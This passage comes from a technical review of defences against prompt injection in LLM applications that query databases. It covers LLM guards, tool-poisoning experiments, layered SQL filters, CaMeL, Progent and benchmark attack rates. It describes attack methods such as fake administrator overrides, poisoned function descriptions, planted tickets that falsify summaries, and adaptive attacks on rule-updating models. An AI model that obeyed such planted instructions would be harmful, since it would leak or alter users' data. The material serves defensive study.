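| Read out the users table | Query rewriting or preloading |
| Delete the users table despite a ban on changes | Query checking |
| Read another user's data despite a ban | Query rewriting or preloading |
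| Make the chatbot deny that there are any jobs | LLM guard |
| Replace a user's email address through a job posting | Query checking or LLM guard |

Query checking and rewriting run in ordinary code, so they do not depend on the model's judgement. Checking took 0.7 milliseconds on average and rewriting 1.87 milliseconds, too short for a chatbot user to notice.

Preloading offers weaker protection than the table suggests. The model can answer a legitimate question about the user's profile without a query, but an attacker may still get it to write one. Preloading helps most if the developer then removes the account's access to the database table. It suits small amounts of data, because everything in the prompt adds to the cost of each model call.

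The guard is the only one of the four defences that stops the false answer about jobs, an attack whose SQL is harmless. The team tested three versions on 60 planted prompts written by its two security analysts. Given only the database rows, GPT-3.5 detected 55% of the attacks. It detected 88% when it also had the user's question, and 100% when it had to write a thought about the rows before deciding. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with the first two versions but detected 93% with the third.

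To save time, the team put a small classifier in front of the guard, so the application calls the larger model only when the classifier finds no attack. This cut the time for the 60 prompts, all of them attacks, from 147 seconds to 64, or about one second each. (Pedro and colleagues give 0.43 seconds per sample, which would fit 150 samples, the size of another of their tests.) When the rows are harmless, the application has to run both the classifier and the larger model, so a real shop would save much less.

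In the largest test, the guard used GPT-3.5 and detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five. It raised no false alarms on 150 harmless query results. These are good figures, but the test was fairly easy. The analysts wrote some of the prompts and a language model wrote variations, and the team had used some of the same material to choose the best version of the guard. The analysts wrote their prompts to fool the applications, and nobody tried to fool the guard as well. Pedro and colleagues acknowledge that a targeted attack might get past it.

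The 150 harmless results came from GPT-4, not from a real database. Even if they were typical, a test of this size could easily miss a 1% false alarm rate. At that rate, a shop whose chatbot ran 10,000 queries a day would wrongly block about 100 of them.

Together, the four techniques stopped every attack that Pedro and colleagues had identified. Their first recommendation is still to use parameterised queries or fixed interfaces and not let the model write SQL at all. They also recommend database permissions, which they left out of LangShield only because a developer has to set them in the database.

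### Maintenance and approvals

With narrow functions, employees have to wait for a developer to add support for each new type of question. If an employee urgently needs a figure that no function provides, somebody may restore `run_report` temporarily and forget to remove it. OWASP warns about functions that remain available after a trial has ended.

Row-level security policies need review whenever the database schema changes. A policy that is too loose exposes data. One that is too strict hides data without an error message, so the chatbot might tell a customer that he has no orders when he does. The developer can catch both mistakes with a test that logs in as each of two customers and requests both customers' orders each time.

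Narrow functions and permissions cannot stop a refund that an authorised employee is allowed to make but did not intend. OWASP therefore recommends that a person approve actions with serious consequences. Supabase and the Coalition for Secure AI both warn that people get tired of approval requests, and the Coalition adds that many applications let users switch them off. It suggests using a configuration that ordinary users cannot change, or having the server request confirmation itself.

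Bastion points out that requiring approval for every database query would make an assistant unusable. It proposes letting the assistant read non-sensitive data without approval, showing the user a preview of each change with the option to cancel, and requiring explicit approval for deleting data, sending messages outside the company or reading sensitive records. An approval can also go out of date. The NSA notes that an MCP server's functions or data access can often change after a user has approved the server, without a new request for consent.

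At the shop, employees would need to approve only refunds and replies to customers. The approval screen should show the exact order number, amount and recipient that the application's code will use. If the model writes the summary on that screen, a planted ticket could change what the employee reads before approving.

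## Defences in the model and in what it is allowed to read

Narrow functions and database permissions limit what a harmful call can do. They cannot stop a planted ticket from falsifying a summary, and some employees need functions with wide access. Developers therefore also try to prevent harmful calls. Some train the model to ignore instructions in data, or filter its inputs and outputs. Others design the application so that the model chooses its calls before it reads anything an attacker may have written.

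### Why a prompt has no placeholder

A parameterised query stops SQL injection by reserving a placeholder for the value, but a prompt has no equivalent. A developer can label the customer's message as data, but the model reads the label and the message together, and either can influence its output.

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns against comparing the two attacks. He argues that a database treats instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. Marking the data and training the model to prioritise instructions are attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not have. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete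 fix, and worries that developers who know SQL injection will expect one.

One writer prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but they can only reduce the risk from a model. They should assume that an attacker can use every function the model has, and restrict those functions in ordinary code. If the remaining risk is too high, they should not use a model for the job.

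Others accept most of this but still find the comparison useful. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, traces both attacks to mixing data with commands. Old telephone networks had the same flaw, which let callers whistle control tones into the phone until the industry moved control signals to a separate channel. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that against earlier attacks of this family, trying to recognise malicious input failed, while enforcing the separation of data from commands worked. Natural language has no grammar that marks where a value begins and ends, so they would enforce the separation outside the model, in a program that decides which calls may run.

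The "next token" argument also does not rule out a future design that enforces a separation between instructions and data. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares such models to ordinary computers, which store programs and data in the same memory and stop data from being executed only because engineers added that protection. The paper proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data in the same way, but the proof assumes that nothing enforces a separation between them.

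StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains a model to follow only the instruction channel. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) notes that this requires retraining, which developers who access a model through an API may be unable to do. The separation also relies on what the model has learned, and specially optimised text can still make it follow instructions in the data.

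In practice, David C and his critics both advise much the same thing, putting the firm limits outside the model. The comparison with SQL injection explains the cause of the problem well, and it misleads mainly when developers expect an equally simple fix. Even a perfect fix would not remove the need for access control. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that web applications still needed it after parameterised queries became available.

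### Eight defences on four small models

*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2026) tested several defences against attacks that try to trigger one particular function call. It used four small open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Granite 3.2 8B and Granite 3.3 8B. Each model received 172 questions from a public test of function calling and had to choose the right function and arguments. Without an attack, Llama succeeded on 66% of the questions and Qwen on 92%, with the two Granite models in between.

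The attacker wanted the model to call `get_result`, a function with a neutral name and one parameter that had to be true. The function's code sent a web service text containing an SQL command to drop the users table. An attack counted as successful if the model chose this function with the right argument, so the test did not delete a real table. Unusually, the models could read every function's code. Dolcetti and colleagues argue that a company might allow this for functions it hosts itself.

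They tried three attacks:

- In direct prompt injection, the user's question contains a fake override from an administrator, together with the definition of `get_result`.
- In simple tool poisoning, the attacker adds `get_result` to the list of functions and appends an instruction to call it to every function's description.
- In renaming tool poisoning, the attacker also changes the functions' code. The descriptions direct the model to a variable in the code, and the variable contains the instruction.

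Four of the eight defences change the functions or the way the application chooses them. In the first, a small program picks the function whose text is most similar to the question. Obfuscation replaces the names of functions and variables with meaningless ones. In rewriting, a separate model writes new descriptions from the code alone. Watermarking adds a code to the name of each legitimate function, calculated with a secret key that the attacker does not have. The table gives the percentage of attempts that led to the harmful call:

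| Attack | Model | No defence | Similarity | Obfuscation | Rewriting | Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | Qwen3 | 94 | 99 | 87 | 94 | 92 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 58 | 40 | 87 | 57 | 53 |
| | Granite 3.2 | 56 | 69 | 55 | 62 | 47 |
| | Granite 3.3 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple poisoning | Qwen3 | 95 | 21 | 94 | 0 | 95 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 23 | 13 | 38 | 0 | 20 |
| | Granite 3.2 | 12 | 64 | 28 | 0 | 6 |
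| | Granite 3.3 | 51 | 99 | 19 | 0 | 56 |
| Renaming poisoning | Qwen3 | 74 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 63 |
| | Llama 3.2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| | Granite 3.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | Granite 3.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No direct injection worked on Granite 3.3, but half of the simple poisoning attempts did, so a model that resists one attack may not resist another. Rewriting the descriptions removed the attacker's text and stopped both kinds of poisoning on all four models. It had no effect on direct injection, where the attacker's text is in the question.

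With watermarking, the application rejected every call to the harmful function because the name lacked a valid code. The watermarking column understates this protection because it shows only how often the model chose that function. Llama often copied the codes wrongly, so even with no attack under way, the application rejected 50% of its calls, compared with 1% to 3% for the other models.

In the remaining four defences, a small model trained to detect harmful content looks for signs of an attack. The table shows how many of the successful attacks it caught, with a range where the result differed between the four models:

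| What the detector examines | Direct injection | Simple poisoning | Renaming poisoning | False alarms with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The functions' descriptions and code | 20–26% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
| Whether the chosen call suits the question | 95–97% | 5–19% | 100% | 11–13% |
| Whether the available functions suit the question | 100% | 44–54% | 0–50% | 47% |

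Combining the first two detectors would catch every attack in the test but also block about one honest request in five. Every direct attack used the same template, which weakens the evidence from the perfect score against direct injection. Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that no single defence works against every attack and that detectors of this kind are not yet ready for real use.

Their three attacks all call a function that should not be there. The shop's code would have stopped the direct injection, since it raises an error for any unrecognised function name. None of the attacks tests the case where a customer gets the model to call `run_report` with a harmful query. That function is legitimate and has a valid watermark and an accurate description.

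### A layered filter for database questions

Motlagh, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Become Payloads*, built a filter specifically for applications in which a model writes SQL. It has three layers:

1. A keyword filter searches the user's message for words such as "drop" and for characters common in SQL injection.
2. A small language model judges whether the message is an attack. The team trained it on known SQL injections and on ordinary conversations with an airline's customer service.
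3. An SQL filter examines the command before the database runs it. It allows only certain characters and rejects a list of forbidden words.

The team tested the filter on an application that answers questions about flights, with GPT-4o writing the SQL. The attack prompts were of five kinds: plain SQL injection, requests to ignore the rules, unfinished text for the model to complete, disguised wording, and mixtures of these. The small model and the SQL filter together caught 95% of the disguised attacks and all of the others. They also flagged 2.7% of legitimate messages.

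Adding the keyword filter caught no further attacks and raised the false alarm rate to 4.86%. On these figures, a developer should leave it out. A shop that receives 10,000 honest questions a day would block about 270 of them with two layers and 486 with all three.

The SQL filter raised no false alarms on its own, which is surprising, because its forbidden words include `GROUP`, `BY` and `JOIN`. If the filter applies that list literally, it would reject a query that counts the shop's orders by month or lists them by date. The legitimate questions in the test presumably needed only simple queries. The filter would let through a plain `SELECT` of every customer's name and email address, since that query contains none of the listed words. The small model would have to catch that query, and it was trained mostly on recognisable SQL injection.

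Motlagh and colleagues measured how many of a fixed set of prompts the filter caught. Their benchmark does not test attackers who see a refusal, work out which layer caused it and try again. The team acknowledges that disguised wording can still get through, and that its assumption of one SQL command at a time may not hold. Narisetty and colleagues review research in which attackers who knew how a defence worked and adapted to it defeated most published filters, often more than 90% of the time.

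David C is particularly wary of blocking known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. A filter can still stop careless attackers and alert the shop to others. LangShield's LLM guard did well on a fixed set of planted prompts, but for the same reasons it should supplement the database limits, not replace them.

### Choosing the calls before reading the data

The application can limit what an attacker's text can influence, without having to recognise the attack. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from somebody, its rights drop to that person's rights. Once the shop's assistant has read a ticket from customer 17, it could do only what customer 17 may do, so a planted request for everyone's email address would fail.

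The rule also blocks much legitimate work. An employee could not have the assistant read the ticket and then check the warehouse's records, because a customer has no access to them. The Record reports that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes less drastic designs based on the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with serious consequences. In one pattern, plan-then-execute, the model produces its full list of calls before it reads any results, and the application runs exactly those calls in that order.

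The paper's case studies include an agent that writes SQL. At the shop, the pattern might work like this:

1. An analyst asks how many complaints each product received in May.
2. The model reads the question and the database schema, and writes one query.
3. The application checks the query and runs it.
4. The rows go straight to the analyst's screen, or to a second model that has no functions and can only write a summary.

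If a complaint contains an instruction, no model with access to functions reads it. This would have stopped the attack that changed an email address on the test job site, much like Na2SQL's limit of one query per prompt. But it also prevents the model from looking at a few rows to see how the dates are written, or correcting a query after an odd result. The summary in step 4 can still be false.

Plan-then-execute does not help when the user is the attacker, because the user's message shapes the plan. Another pattern partly addresses this by removing the message once the model has used it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and includes an instruction to grant a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, and the application then deletes the request from the context. The model therefore writes its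 answer from the offers in the database, without the instruction in its context. But the instruction is still in the context when the model writes the query, so the developer must also restrict what that query can reach.

### CaMeL: tracking where each value came from

A fixed plan prevents an attacker from adding a call, but his text can still become an argument of a call already in the plan. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), closes much of this gap by tracking the origin of every value. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), Schneier welcomed CaMeL as a seemingly important advance because it treats the model as an untrusted component of a larger system.

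CaMeL uses two models. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but it cannot call functions. Suppose that an employee asks the shop's assistant to tell the customer in ticket 731 about the order he mentions. The privileged model, which has not seen the ticket, might write this program:

```python
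ticket = get_ticket(731)
order_id = quarantined_model("Which order number is mentioned?", ticket.body)
order = lookup_order(order_id)
reply_to_ticket(731, order.status)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may read it. The label on `order_id` shows that it came from the ticket. The label on `order.status` allows only staff and the customer who placed the order to read it. Before each call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the developer's rules.

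Suppose customer 17 wrote the ticket and gave customer 52's order number. The employee's account may look up any order, so the third line succeeds. The interpreter stops the fourth line because customer 17 is not permitted to read that order's status. If the ticket also asks for every customer's email address, that request has no effect because the program contains no such call. The labels keep the right to use data attached to the data itself, roughly as Hardy wanted for the compiler's files.

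In AgentDojo, a public test of agents on tasks such as banking and office work, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for the undefended agent. No attack within CaMeL's stated threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, and developers have to rebuild an existing agent to adopt it.

Narisetty and colleagues list several things that CaMeL cannot do:

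- It trusts the user's request. It can protect the employees' assistant from planted tickets, but a customer who types an attack into the chat is the user. An employee who pastes a customer's text into her own request causes the same problem.
- It does not protect the wording of an answer, so a planted ticket can still produce a misleading summary.
- It leaks some information indirectly. Suppose that a program stops with an error whenever a customer has an unpaid bill. Somebody who can see whether the next step ran then learns about the bill, although no labelled value has reached him.
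- It struggles when the untrusted text is supposed to determine the action. If an employee asks the assistant to do whatever today's tickets require, nobody can write the program before reading the tickets. CaMeL then falls back on asking the user to approve such actions.

Progent is easier to add to an existing agent. It checks the name and arguments of each call against a set of rules but does not track where the arguments came from. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds similar tools, tested it with a small Qwen model on part of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. They then tried to persuade the model that updates Progent's rules to allow the harmful action, by disguising it as a necessary, approved step. These attacks succeeded 2.6% of the time.

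The result is encouraging because the attackers knew the defence. But they tried only one way of adapting, and they suspect that the polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2% without it, and needed about 15 times as many model calls. This burden is much greater than the one reported for CaMeL, probably in part because the model was small.

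### How often current models give way

The best models now resist most planted instructions without any of these designs. The security firm Gray Swan runs the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which measures how often an attacker succeeds in one attempt and within 15. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes success rates against Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates within 15 attempts were 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls that model the company's most robust yet on the same benchmark.

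*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports results that OpenAI published on 7 October. The model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so instructions hidden in data still worked nearly 3% of the time. For an assistant that reads tickets, these are the attacks that matter most. OpenAI used its own test, so the figure does not show whether GPT-6 Sol is better or worse than Opus 5.

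Results for the same model also vary widely between tests. On the IPI benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8. In a coding environment, VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacking program had a success rate of 7.03% against the same model, or 2.09% with added safeguards. Opus 5 did better than Claude Sonnet 5 on the IPI benchmark but worse in a browser, where attackers succeeded 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

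The attack success rate for Opus 5 in the browser fell to zero across 129 scenarios with two added layers of protection, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. This is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a low success rate. If attacks worked in 2% of scenarios, a test of this size would still produce no successful attacks about 7% of the time.

New tests also tend to reveal new weaknesses. PromptArmor, a security company, built *FrontierBreach* around long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The company says *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. A developer who looked only at older benchmarks might have thought that model immune.

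These figures mostly concern planted instructions. None of them measures how well a model protects a shop's database, where a customer can ask about somebody else's order without planting any instructions.

### What a low success rate means for a patient attacker

An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

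```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − success rate per attempt)^attempts
```

At a rate of 0.2%, the attacker has a 3% chance within 15 attempts, 18% within 100 and 86% within 1,000. In reality attempts are not independent, as a comparison with published results shows:

| Model and test | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
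| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, IPI benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, IPI benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. The measured rates are lower than the calculated ones, and the gap grows with the number of attempts, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing one of the hard ones, so his next attempt is less likely than average to succeed. The formula therefore gives a rough upper estimate for these tests, but a skilled attacker may exceed it by learning more from each failure than the attackers in the tests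 did.

An attacker can also spread his attempts over many targets. If he plants one instruction in each of 10,000 shops and the average success rate is 0.2%, he can expect about 20 successes. This holds even if the attempts are not independent, because the expected number depends only on the average rate.

Willison (2025) argues that nobody would accept a defence against SQL injection that was only 99% effective, because no application with a relational database would be safe. A parameterised query gives the same protection on the thousandth attempt as on the first. A programmer who makes a mistake in one can correct it and restore full protection, but a model that fails once in 500 attempts has no particular line of code to correct.

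A low success rate gives the shop time to notice an attack. David C points out that an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine his text, and advises developers to log and investigate failed function calls. The shop could suspend a chat after its code rejects a few calls, and hold back further tickets from a customer whose last one contained instructions for the assistant. At 0.2% per attempt, an attacker limited to five attempts would succeed about 1% of the time. He could open new accounts, but the shop can slow that down, and each failed attempt gives its staff another chance to notice the attack.
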